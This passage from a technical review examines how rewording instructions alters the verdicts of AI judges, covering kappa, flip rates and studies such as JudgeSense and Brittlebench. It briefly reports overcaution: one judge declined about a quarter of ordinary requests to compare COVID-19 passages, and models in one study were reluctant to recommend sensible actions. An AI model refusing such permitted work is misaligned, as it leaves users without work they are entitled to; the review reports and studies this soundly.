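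The bar excluded 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task, six of them involving ratings of coherence. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model lost two of its four tasks, the middle one lost one and the largest lost none. Developers who want a small, cheap judge are therefore the most likely to find that its sensitivity to wording is unknown. The bar also doesn't remove all of the bias. As the table shows, a judge with 10% noise still appears a fifth less sensitive than it is, and the gap is wider if noise and wording mostly affect the same close comparisons.

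### Kappa

Some experiments report kappa. Its formula shows how it corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two sets of verdicts would match if they were unrelated but each verdict kept its overall share. The table gives invented results for two judges. Each judge compares 1,000 pairs under two wordings and changes its verdict on 90 of them.

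| Verdicts under the two wordings | Judge that splits evenly | Judge that mostly chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 455 | 855 |
| B, then B | 455 | 55 |
| A, then B | 45 | 45 |
| B, then A | 45 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 91% | 91% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The second judge chooses A 90% of the time under each wording, so chance alone would produce an agreement rate of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Its kappa is lower because most of its agreement is expected by chance. The flip rate is still the better guide to how many training labels would change, and it is the same for both judges.

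Kappa does not remove repeat noise. If the first judge flips on 40 pairs when given the same prompt again, its kappa on repetition is 0.92. The right baseline for its kappa of 0.82 across wordings is therefore 0.92, not 1. For example, Weng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess flip rate of their four main judges but only a moderate kappa.

A judge that always answers A never flips. Its chance agreement is 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Repetition won't reveal the problem either, because the judge gives the same answer every time. *JudgeSense* checks for it by calculating the entropy of each judge's answers. With two options, entropy is 1 bit when the judge uses them equally and 0 when it uses only one. The lowest value was 0.881 bits, about what a 70–30 split gives.

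For ratings on a scale, a weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The quadratic version sets the penalty to the square of the distance between ratings, so a change from 4 to 3 has a penalty of 1 and a change from 5 to 1 a penalty of 16.

### Why close pairs flip

A simple model helps to show how wording and noise combine. It is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. The log-odds of choosing A are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of A. They are positive when the judge favours A and negative when it favours B. Suppose they are a sum of four parts:

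log-odds of A = margin of the item + lean of the wording + scatter + noise

The margin is how strongly the judge favours A on an item under a reference wording. The lean is the shift a new wording causes on every item. Scatter is the additional shift the new wording causes on each particular item, and it averages to zero across items. Noise is the variation from run to run.

In the landlord comparison, the judge gave A a probability of 0.58, which is a margin of 0.32 in log-odds. If the new wording has a lean of −0.14 and a scatter of −0.30 on this item, the log-odds fall by 0.44 to −0.12, the probability falls to 0.47 and the verdict flips to B. The same shift would not change the verdict on a pair where the judge gives A a probability of 0.95, because the log-odds would fall from 2.94 to 2.50 and the probability to 0.92.

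Noise also matters most for close pairs. If noise adds 0.2 in A's favour on the next run, the landlord verdict returns to A, but the clear pair flips only if noise adds more than 2.5 in B's favour. The 5.4% figure assumes that noise and wording act independently, which is only approximately true because they tend to flip the same items.

The direction of the flips helps distinguish lean from scatter, provided that A always stands for the same kind of answer, such as the blunter one. If 80 flips go from A to B and 10 go from B to A, the share of labels favouring the blunter answer drops by 7 points, which suggests a lean. If 45 go each way, the share stays the same, which suggests scatter or noise.

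In the model, a flip rate also depends on the items as well as the judge. If the margins are spread evenly from −4 to 4, a lean of −0.44 flips the items with margins between 0 and 0.44, or 5.5% of the total. If they are spread evenly from −2 to 2, the same lean flips 11%.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a more extreme case of this dependence. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against checklists of ten points each. Zhu calculated KR-20, a standard statistic for how consistently the parts of a test rank the people who take it. KR-20 was nearly the same for the judge's marks (0.5223) as for marks known to contain no errors (0.5231), so it did not reveal the judge's mistakes. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in quality.

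Items that people find clear may still be close calls for the judge. On Weng and colleagues' clear items, the excess flip rates of GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were 2.7%, 3.3% and 3.7%. On the full set from the same source, about half of which is ambiguous, the rates were 3.2%, 3.6% and 3.6%. If close margins cause most flips, these judges must have close margins on many items that people find clear.

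### Mistakes in reading the results

A judge can give the same labels every time it sees one wording and still give different labels when the wording changes. In a small pilot, Zhu had a judge score twenty answers twice and got identical scores, for a reliability of 1.000. Repeating the same prompt measures only sampling noise, so this result doesn't show how rewording the prompt would affect the scores.

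Zhu's remedy is to present every item under each of several wordings. The experimenter can then estimate wording variance, the part of the variation in labels that comes from the choice among equivalent wordings. Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate. In 200 simulated studies with 210 answers each, the average estimate was 0.177, close to the true 0.175, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183, so the estimate from a single study could easily be near zero or twice the true value.

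Adding more judges may add little evidence if they are similar. *JudgeSense* tested 25 judges, but several were related, such as the three Qwen3 models, which come from one company and differ mainly in size. When *JudgeSense* treated every judge as independent, the loss from rewording exceeded the two-point threshold on all four tasks. Clustering the judges by vendor, to account for similarity between models from the same company, increased the standard errors by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and only two tasks still passed. Choosing the better of two answers, the task closest to producing preference labels, narrowly missed.

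An earlier version of *JudgeSense* tested three Anthropic models, found that they differed little from one another, and wrongly concluded that the task affects stability more than the choice of judge does. The developers withdrew this claim once they had results for models from eight vendors, which showed that the task and the judge matter about equally.

Another mistake is to compare wordings that the judge applied to different items. *Constitutional AI* has this problem because it drew one of its sixteen principles at random for each comparison. If one principle happened to receive more of the close comparisons, its labels would look less stable for that reason alone. *JudgeSense* has five wordings for each task but tests each item with only two of them. This design can show how often rewording changes a verdict, but not which wording is responsible.

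The developers nearly released a version of the benchmark with a worse form of this confusion. While rebuilding it, they assigned pairs of wordings to items in a fixed rotation, and the items alternated between correct and incorrect answers. The two cycles coincided, so whether an answer was correct could be predicted from its pair of wordings. For two of the wordings, 75% of the items had the same correct label. A judge that always gave the same answer would have seemed to respond strongly to the wording.

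The developers had rebuilt *JudgeSense* because its first version had several serious defects. The items were written directly into the program, and in the comparisons between two answers, the correct one always came first, as answer A. Nearly every judge chose A on every pair, which the developers first took as a sign of position bias. But a perfect judge would also have chosen A every time, so the data could not distinguish an excellent judge from one that chose A regardless of the answers.

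The third defect was in a question about factual accuracy. Most wordings asked whether a response was correct, but one asked whether it contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite. Hwang and colleagues allowed for this reversal when they tested questions and their negations, but the first *JudgeSense* compared the raw answers. It therefore counted a judge as inconsistent for answering both questions correctly.

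The mistake was revealed when eight of nine judges had almost exactly the same flip rate, about 37%. Models from different companies were unlikely to share a weakness so exactly, so the developers concluded that the rate came from the test. They have since discarded the figure and the data, and all the wordings in the new version require answers in the same direction.

The new version also shows each pair of answers in both orders, so always choosing the first is right exactly half the time. On the developers' comparisons of two answers, always choosing the longer one is right 50.8% of the time. They now recommend testing a benchmark with rules like these, which involve no judgement, before using it on models.

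## Sensitivity to phrasing in language models generally

Most research on phrasing concerns models that answer questions rather than models that judge answers. Experimenters usually take a benchmark with an answer key, reword the prompts, grade the new answers against the same key, and measure how much the score changes. Researchers call this effect prompt sensitivity.

### Early measurements

Elazar and colleagues measured consistency by calculating how often a pretrained language model gives the same answer to different phrasings of a query. *JudgeSense* later used the same agreement rate for its judges. This rate doesn't need an answer key, because a model that gives the same wrong answer twice is still consistent.

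Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how accuracy changed when they altered only the formatting of prompts, such as capitalization, spacing and the separators between parts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this literature, reports that their largest gap between two formats with the same meaning was 76 percentage points. That figure is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to how much a typical format change affects accuracy.

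In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) paraphrased the instructions given to 20 models on 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million instances in all. The paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking. This means that rewording affected some models more than others, so a wording that suits one model may not suit another.

Larger models were sometimes more sensitive to phrasing. The same review reports that Cao and colleagues (2024) found that the standard deviation of scores across prompts rose from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter one, although the larger model did better on average. The larger model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart, and the worst scored only 9.38%.

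### Tests of newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models. It altered benchmark questions in four ways: introducing typos or misplaced spaces, padding the prompt with extra characters, adding context such as a persona, and having GPT-4o paraphrase the question. A change counted as preserving the meaning if the correct answer stayed the same and the question still contained everything needed to reach it. An AI judge checked 2,400 examples of the riskiest changes and found that only five failed this standard.

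The table shows results for five of the models. Each figure is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of that kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
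| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

The default setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than a careless user would make. Paraphrasing is the closest of the four changes to an equivalent wording, and it lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by at most 1.18 points. GPT-5 lost more, but the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning, which probably made it do worse than it would in normal use. Both commercial models date from 2025, so their successors may behave differently.

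Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing may have lowered average accuracy only slightly because the models are robust to it, or because GPT-4o reworded the questions in language that other models process easily. Average accuracy can also drop only slightly when many answers change. Even without a paraphrase, a single change of any kind altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

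To separate hard questions from unstable answers, the researchers split the variance in correctness into two parts. Let *Y* be 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Then:

variance of *Y* = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The first part is large when a model always gets some questions right and others wrong, and the second is large when it gets the same question right in one version and wrong in another. The second part made up about half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

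Half of the variance can correspond to fairly few changed answers. A model with 90% accuracy has a total variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If half of that (0.045) lies within questions, two randomly drawn versions of a question will differ in correctness 2 × 0.045 = 9% of the time. For a model with 50% accuracy and the same share of variance within questions, they would differ 25% of the time. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their figures include random variation between runs, and they describe the within-question variance as an upper bound on the effect of the changes. That variance covers typos and padding as well as paraphrases.

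Reasoning in writing before answering helped Claude Opus 4.5 only a little, reducing its average loss across three kinds of damage to words from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that later models in general depend less on carefully chosen examples in the prompt, but may still be sensitive to its phrasing, the requested output format or an implicit evaluation rubric.

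If experimenters could predict which wordings will fail, they could avoid them. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make such predictions for two small open models, using 11,469 factual questions with nine rewordings each. On questions from the TriviaQA collection, the best method's predictions of whether the model would answer a given wording correctly were accurate about 66% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the most accurate method reached 71%, but the model correctly answered only about a fifth of the prompts that method marked as answerable.

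When asked to predict its own success, Llama 3.1 8B predicted that it would succeed on nearly every prompt. Fewer than half of these predictions were correct on TriviaQA, and about 11% were correct on HotpotQA.

One of their examples shows how a rewording can change the question. The original asks which city the Blue and White Niles meet in, and the correct answer is Khartoum. The rewording asks at which "geographical location" they meet, and the model answered "Sudan's confluence". This is wrong according to the answer key, but the new question no longer asks for a city. The change of scope may explain the failure just as well as instability in the model would.

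### Is the sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how experimenters score answers. Some scoring programs look for an answer in a particular form and mark a correct synonym as wrong. Others use likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options instead of having it write an answer. A prompt that makes a different answer format more likely can then lower the model's score, even if the model would have written the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, changing the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

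One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates for each. It scored the answers by the conventional method where one existed, and also with an AI judge that saw the question, the correct answer and the model's response. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the AI judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

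Rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and calculated the average correlation between rankings, where 1 means an identical order. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the correlation rose from 0.30 with likelihood scoring to 0.92 with the AI judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, it was 0.96 with both the AI judge and a scoring program that recognised equivalent expressions, so careful rules can remove the artifact without an AI judge.

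These results are strong evidence that scoring inflated some of the older figures, perhaps including the most dramatic ones, but they don't show that the models' answers were stable. Hua and colleagues had people mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. On 73% of the questions (86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond), the answers were either all right or all wrong. On the other 27%, correctness varied between templates even though people did the marking.

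An answer has more chances to change across twelve templates than between two, so the rate for any two templates is lower. Hua and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 across templates, which limits how high that rate can be. Two unrelated sets of right-or-wrong marks disagree by chance at most 50% of the time, so two templates disagree at most (1 − 0.81) × 50% of the time, or about 9%. For GPQA Diamond, where kappa was 0.67, the limit is about 16%. Some of this disagreement may be repeat noise, which the study did not measure.

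Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly varied between templates, yet on 14% of the sampled questions the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. Someone comparing models by their average scores can often ignore changes that mostly cancel out like this, but a developer who trains on preference labels uses each label individually.

*JudgeSense* answers the objection by pointing out that a judge chooses from a small fixed set of verdicts, such as A or B. If it says A under one wording and B under another, the change did not come from a scoring program marking a synonym wrong. *JudgeSense* adds that replacing rigid scoring with an AI judge makes the judge's own sensitivity to wording more important. Hua and colleagues tried a second AI judge on ARC-Challenge and got nearly identical accuracies, but this check did not vary the wording of the judge's instruction. Both judges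 were also given the correct answer, which made their task easier than deciding which of two letters to a landlord is better.

The reply is weaker for Constitutional AI's soft labels, because taking them from probabilities is a form of likelihood scoring. Rescaling the two probabilities removes a change that affects both equally, but not one that favours a particular letter. This artifact should be smaller when only the principle is reworded than when an experimenter rewrites the whole template, because the options and the answer format stay the same.

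### A bias that survives rewording

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether models are too reluctant to recommend an action. Each of their 1,880 questions describes a physical situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asks whether using the tool is "a wise choice". A rule gives each action a score *s* from −3 to 3 for how much closer it brings the situation to normal. The correct answer is yes if *s* is above zero.

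The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

probability of yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*s* − *τ*)))

Here *a* measures how closely the answers follow the score, and *τ* is the score at which the fitted probability of yes reaches one half. A positive *τ* means the model answers yes less often than the rule warrants. In the rewording test, *τ* was positive for all sixteen open models under the original question.

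Dong and colleagues replaced "a wise choice" with five other phrasings, such as whether the tool was appropriate or whether using it made sense. *τ* stayed positive for all sixteen models under four of the phrasings and for fifteen models under the fifth. The order of the models from most to least reluctant also stayed roughly the same, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.96.

The size of the bias was less stable. Asking whether the tool was "the right tool" lowered *τ* by a median of only 0.08, but asking whether using it "makes sense" lowered it by 0.87. For example, a hypothetical model with *a* = 0.5 and *τ* = 2.5 would answer yes to an action with a score of 1 about 32% of the time. Lowering *τ* by 0.87 would raise this to 42%, which is still less than half.

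Dong and colleagues also reversed the question, using three wordings that asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" favoured acting. Four models (three from the Qwen3.5 family and GLM-4-32B) switched from reluctant to eager under all three. They had a strong bias towards the word "no" and mostly gave that answer whichever way the question was asked. Seven others stayed reluctant under all three, and the remaining five gave mixed results or curves too flat to interpret.

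The five ordinary rewordings could not have revealed the preference for "no", because "no" meant not acting in all of them. A bias that persists across many equivalent wordings may therefore be a response to something they all share. The models in this test answered in one word, with reasoning switched off. Hwang and colleagues had their judges reason first and found only small biases in most Llama and OpenAI models.

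### Proposed explanations

One explanation is that models handle familiar wording better. *Adam's Law* (2026) proposes choosing the paraphrase with the most frequent wording. It estimates a sentence's frequency by combining the frequencies of its words, which can come from any large collection of text. A match between this estimate and a model's performance would therefore be only indirect evidence about what the model saw in training. The estimate also ignores word order, so it can't explain why a judge changes its verdict when an exception moves to the front of a policy with the same words.

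Razavi and colleagues found some support for familiarity as an explanation. Models were more likely to answer correctly when a rewording stayed close to the original question, and the researchers suspect that the originals were in the models' training data. But a rewording that strays further is also more likely to change the question, as in the Khartoum example, and the comparison doesn't separate this effect from familiarity.

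Tokenisation may also help explain this sensitivity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typo can break a familiar token into unfamiliar pieces. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared several kinds of change in eleven small models with at most 4 billion parameters. They measured how far each change moved the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model. In Qwen1.5 4B, reordering tokens moved it further than swapping one token for a synonym. Typos moved it further than stray spaces and punctuation did, and paraphrases moved it least of these three.

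This order fits the results of Romanou and colleagues, in which damaged words lowered every model's accuracy more than paraphrases did. The order doesn't isolate the effect of tokenisation, because a typo also removes information that a reader would use. Distances between hidden states also don't measure changes in answers.

Liu and Chu connect the two mathematically. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the hidden states for two wordings, and let *g* be the gradient, which describes how quickly the log-probability of an answer changes as the hidden state moves away from *h*₀. For small movements, the change in log-probability is approximately *g* · (*h*₁ − *h*₀), so its size is at most:

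‖*g*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖

One study found that the distance between the hidden states for two wordings of a prompt grew from almost zero to about 70 across the layers of Llama 3.2 3B. In an image classifier, by contrast, the hidden states for pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers. The language model therefore has no built-in tendency to merge wordings with the same meaning, and the upper limit on how much its answers can differ stays high.

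A high limit allows a large difference but doesn't require one, and the formula is accurate only for small movements. Liu and Chu also found that, within each family of models, a higher average limit went with a higher score on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. When they forced the hidden states for two wordings to be equal at a chosen layer, sensitivity consistently fell. This is the only one of these explanations that has been tested causally, but the result is narrow because any effect of wording has to pass through the hidden states, so making them equal should reduce it whatever the original cause.

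The quantity ‖*g*‖ is sometimes called saliency, but it has little to do with how prominent a clause is to a reader. Weng and colleagues raised prominence as a possible factor when exceptions are placed at the front of a policy. The closest test in Liu and Chu's work replaced one word with a synonym in either the first or the second half of a prompt. Changes to the second half mattered more in some of the smaller models, but changes to the first half mattered more in Qwen1.5 4B, so it remains unclear whether prominence changes a judge's verdict.

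### From questions to principles

Weng and colleagues pointed out that rewording a question does not change its correct answer, whereas the correct verdict under a policy depends on the policy's wording. Ideally, therefore, phrasing would not affect how a model answers questions, but a judge that gave the same verdicts after a policy's "must" was changed to "may" would be wrong.

The difference also affects how experimenters check a rewording. Romanou and colleagues could define a harmless change as one that leaves the correct answer the same. That test is circular for a principle, because the experimenter would need to know the correct verdict under the new wording before deciding whether the wording had changed it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by comparing the texts clause by clause, as Weng and colleagues did. Contested items have no agreed answer, so experimenters can't measure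 accuracy on them, but they can still use the agreement rate that Elazar and colleagues used.

The sizes of these effects don't carry over directly to rewording a judge's principle. The 76-point gap came from formatting, and the largest drops in the newer tests came from padding and damaged words. A developer who rewords a principle introduces none of these. Romanou and colleagues also paraphrased the questions, but that is closer to rewording the items a judge sees than the principle it applies. Better comparisons are the paraphrased instructions of Mizrahi and colleagues and the reworded closing question of Dong and colleagues.

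When an experimenter paraphrases each question separately, a bad paraphrase affects only one answer. But a developer may use the same instruction or principle for thousands of comparisons, so even a slight bias in its wording can push thousands of labels in the same direction.

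## Rewording the instruction: changes in choices and in ratings

The broadest measurement of how rewording an instruction affects a judge's verdicts comes from *JudgeSense*, which tested 25 judges on 880 items that people had already labelled. In a typical pair of instructions, one reads "Is this statement factually correct?" and the other has the judge decide whether the statement is "accurate". Both require a yes or a no, and the statement is identical in both.

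| Task | What the judge returns | Items | Mean loss of agreement | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | The better of two responses | 130 | 4.5 points | 1.2 |
| Relevance | The passage that better answers a query | 250 | 3.4 points | 1.0 |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 250 | 5.7 points | 1.2 |
| Coherence | A rating of a summary from 1 to 5 | 250 | 18.1 points | 2.6 |

The losses exclude repeat noise and are averaged over only the 19 to 24 judges per task with at least 90% repeat agreement. The standard errors treat judges from the same company as related. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, but on this basis only factuality and coherence clear the two-point threshold. Preference just misses it after the correction for testing four tasks. If the developers had set the threshold at five points, only coherence would have passed.

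A loss of 4.5 points is small for a single comparison, but a judge with that loss would change about 8,200 of the 182,831 harmlessness labels in Constitutional AI after one rewording, in addition to the labels it would change if given the same wording again.

### The preference task, judge by judge

Few judges are close to the average. The table groups the twenty judges with interpretable results on the preference task by how many percentage points of agreement they lost. The value for Mistral Small is calculated from the average of all twenty.

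| Loss | Judges |
|---|---|
| Under 2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash-ds (0.0), Gemma 4 31B (0.4), Kimi K3 (1.5), Llama 3.3 70B (1.5), Qwen3.7 Flash (1.5), Gemini 3.7 Flash (1.9) |
| 2 to 5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash (2.3), Gemini Flash (2.7), Qwen3 32B (2.7), Qwen (3.1), Qwen3.6 Flash (3.1), Qwen3.8 27B (3.1), Qwen3 14B (5.0) |
| 5 to 10 | Llama 3 8B (5.8), Llama 4 Maverick (5.8), Mistral Medium (6.9), Claude Haiku 4.5 (8.1) |
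| 10 or more | Mistral Small (about 10), Magistral Small (11.2), Llama 4 Scout (13.1) |

The median is about 3 points, and a few sensitive judges pull the mean above it. Three of the six most sensitive come from Mistral, and without them the mean would be 3.6.

With only 130 items, the figures for individual judges are rough. The 95% interval for Llama 4 Scout runs from 7.7 to 19.2 points and the one for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 3.8 to 12.7. Thirteen of the twenty judges showed an effect too small for the test to detect reliably. The figures in the table are precise enough to distinguish Gemma 4 31B from Llama 4 Scout, but not to rank the judges in the middle.

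Model size is a poor predictor of stability. Qwen3 32B lost less than Qwen3 14B on preference, but on relevance it lost 3.6 points and the 14B model lost 0.4. The test included no OpenAI models, and the developers dropped several flagship models because of cost.

Some of the lost agreement may come from unreadable replies instead of flipped choices, because *JudgeSense* counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement. On the preference task, 3.1% of Claude Haiku 4.5's replies and 2.7% of Llama 4 Scout's were unreadable. A developer would lose those labels rather than get the opposite ones. Refusals also remove labels. Claude Sonnet declined about a quarter of the requests to compare passages about COVID-19, while most judges declined none. *JudgeSense* excludes refusals from the agreement rate and separately counts the pairs in which a judge answers under one wording and refuses under the other.

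The preference figure is probably too low for many training sets because of how the items were chosen. The developers kept only comparisons on which at least two people had voted, with a clear majority, and the vote was unanimous on about three quarters of the final items. Training data usually contains more close comparisons, and those flip most easily.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a test of newer judges, supports the same conclusion. It examines nine frontier models on 14 judging tasks, including safety, toxicity and the detection of AI writing. It distinguishes mechanical consistency, which is stability under re-prompting and reframing, from stability when someone disputes the verdict. The flip rates in its summary are for disputed verdicts, so they don't measure the effect of rewording. But the best predictor of which items would be unstable was the size of the majority in a jury's initial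 verdicts. An item that divides the jury is likely to be a close call for each judge.

### Checking the instruction pairs

No independent rater, human or model, checked that the paired instructions in *JudgeSense* are equivalent. The developers ran a model-based check that approved every pair, but they discarded the result because the check had used the program that generated the pairs.

The remaining check is an automatic audit of form. It confirms that both instructions in a pair allow the same set of answers, that "yes" points the same way in both, that each uses vocabulary from its own task, and that the two are not near-duplicates. This would catch a question that had been turned into its negation, but not a shift in the implied threshold, such as the one between "understandable" and "easy to comprehend".

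Two other differences could make one version harder than its partner. In the relevance task, the query appears 9% of the way through the template in one instruction and 46% of the way through in another. Reading difficulty differs by up to 3.7 school grades within a pair.

Filling this gap would take less work than the number of items suggests, because each task has only five instructions, which form ten pairs, for a total of forty pairs across the benchmark. The developers have published all twenty instructions, and a few annotators could apply the six-dimension check of Weng and colleagues to them in a day or two. Until someone does, we can't rule out that part of each loss is a correct response to a change in meaning. This seems unlikely to matter much for the simplest pairs, since it is hard to think of many statements that are accurate but not factually correct.

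### Five wordings of each instruction

Subasic and colleagues report a far larger effect. They combined twelve datasets with various criteria to make 33 configurations, and ran each with five models and five wordings, for 825 conditions. The models were GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all at near-zero temperature. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about a dialogue, or rated a text from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. They never chose between two answers.

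To measure repeat noise, the researchers ran fixed prompts five times on 100 samples per model and obtained a Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two sets of ratings, of 0.89. According to the paper's text, rewording reduced kappa to 0.24, but the detailed results for each criterion and model average 0.40.

Reweighting the detailed results cannot close this gap. The text gives a kappa of 0.21 for the yes-or-no criteria, but the detailed results for those four criteria are 0.26, 0.31, 0.39 and 0.39, all higher. The text also states that only two cases, both judgements of correctness, reached 0.61, but in the detailed results the average for groundedness (whether an answer follows from the evidence supplied) is 0.69.

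The lower figures may include disagreement between models as well as between wordings. Subasic and colleagues report that verdicts on yes-or-no items were identical only 32% of the time, but that the original wording matched the majority of the five wordings on 94.7% of those items. If the other wordings match the majority about as often, each item has on average 5 × 0.053 = 0.265 dissenting verdicts, so at least 73.5% of items must be unanimous. The 32% could come from comparing all 25 verdicts on each item, from five models under five wordings, though this is a guess. The 0.40 figure is safer to quote because it can be traced to particular criteria and models.

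Even a kappa of 0.40 is low. The researchers got almost the same kappa, 0.39, by repeating identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7. By this measure, rewording an instruction at a temperature near zero changed the verdicts about as much as sampling at 0.7 did without any rewording.

Kappa varied widely by criterion. It was 0.69 for groundedness and 0.47 for correctness, but 0.28 for overall ratings from 1 to 10 and 0.26 for the general quality of a dialogue. It also varied within a single model. For gpt-oss-120B, kappa was 0.85 on correctness and 0.15 on whether a response was interesting. Kimi-K2.5 scored 0.90 on groundedness, so rewording hardly changed its judgments there. Subasic and colleagues conclude that concrete criteria are more stable, which fits these results. Principles such as "choose the more harmless answer" seem closer to the vague criteria.

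The researchers looked for features of a wording that would make it more reliable, such as giving the judge a role, using a command instead of a statement, or listing the criteria as bullet points. None of the six features they coded consistently raised agreement between models. They also argue that newer models have the same problem, but their evidence is a comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 on 400 examples. This measures how much the two models agree and does not isolate how much GPT-5.1 changes its verdicts when an instruction is reworded.

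### Scores and rankings

Rewording changed individual scores but did not make the judge noticeably better or worse on average. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the judge's correlation with human scores differed by at most 0.02 between the original wording and the best of the five.

Subasic and colleagues also tested whether rewording changes how models rank. They had one judge score four models under each of the five wordings, using 100 samples per task, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

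| Task | Average tau | Rank positions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, DailyDialog | 1.00 | 0% |
| G-Eval ratings, Topical-Chat | 0.83 | 10% |
| Overall quality, persona dialogues | 0.80 | 10% |
| Summary quality, SummEval | 0.64 | 40% |
| Correctness, SQuAD v2 | 0.18 | 43.3% |

Criteria with higher kappas generally had less stable rankings. Correctness had the least stable ranking despite having one of the higher kappas. Overall quality had one of the lowest kappas, but its ranking on DailyDialog never changed.

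If a new wording makes the judge one point harsher on everything, kappa falls sharply but the ranking stays the same. Rankings are less stable when the models' scores are close. If four capable models answer nearly the same share of SQuAD questions correctly, a few changed verdicts are enough to reorder them. The published rankings don't show how much they would change if the judge scored the same answers again with the same wording, so some of the instability in the correctness rankings may come from the judge's scores varying between runs.

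When a developer gets preference labels by rating each answer separately and preferring the higher score, a uniform shift in ratings would not change the labels, since it moves both scores equally, but scatter would. Kappa on separate ratings therefore overstates the risk to preference labels when rewording mainly causes a uniform shift.

### People given reworded instructions

A kappa of 0.40 would be less worrying if people did no better. To find out, Subasic and colleagues hired ten annotators and gave them the same reworded instructions. The annotators rated 650 data points, with at least three people on each, and never saw the same data point under two different instructions in immediate succession. The researchers calculated four measures of agreement:

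| Measure | Annotators |
|---|---|
| Identical ratings | 0.78 |
| Average pairwise kappa | 0.71 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.63 |

They took the highest, 0.80, as the human baseline. The choice is defensible because they used the same statistic for the judges, but the four values are an odd combination. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha normally give similar results on the same data. They were close for the judges (0.214 and 0.217 on yes-or-no criteria, and 0.28 for both on the others), but differ by 0.17 for the annotators.

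Kappa also can't be higher than the rate at which pairs of ratings agree, but here kappa is 0.80 and the share of identical ratings is 0.78. This could happen if "identical" means that every annotator gave the same rating, which is stricter than agreement between pairs. It could also happen if the researchers rescaled the human figures from a range of −1 to 1, since they describe them as "normalized to 0–1". A reported 0.80 would then be an ordinary kappa of 0.60, and the human advantage would be much smaller, though still present.

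A more basic problem is that the human and model figures measure different kinds of agreement. A model's kappa compares one judge's verdicts under five wordings, while the annotators' kappa compares several people's ratings. Suppose three people never change a rating when the instruction is reworded, but any two of them disagree on 10% of items because they have different standards. If yes and no are equally common, their kappa is 0.80. A model whose verdicts change only when the wording does, and then on 10% of items, also has a kappa of 0.80, even though only the model is sensitive to wording.

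Differences between people can only lower the human figure of 0.80, so one annotator rating under all five wordings would probably be more consistent than that. In that respect the comparison favors the models, yet they are still less consistent. It is harder to tell which side the other differences favor. The annotators rated a different, smaller set of items, and kappa depends on how evenly the ratings are spread. An annotator may also remember an earlier rating of the same text, which a model judging each prompt separately can't do.

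The study therefore gives some reason to think that one model under five wordings is less consistent than a small group of trained people, but it doesn't show how much rewording affects people. Measuring that would require the same person to rate the same items twice under one wording and once under another, with enough time in between to forget. Subtracting the rate at which answers changed under the same wording from the rate at which they changed between wordings would give a human excess flip rate, which could be compared with an AI judge's.

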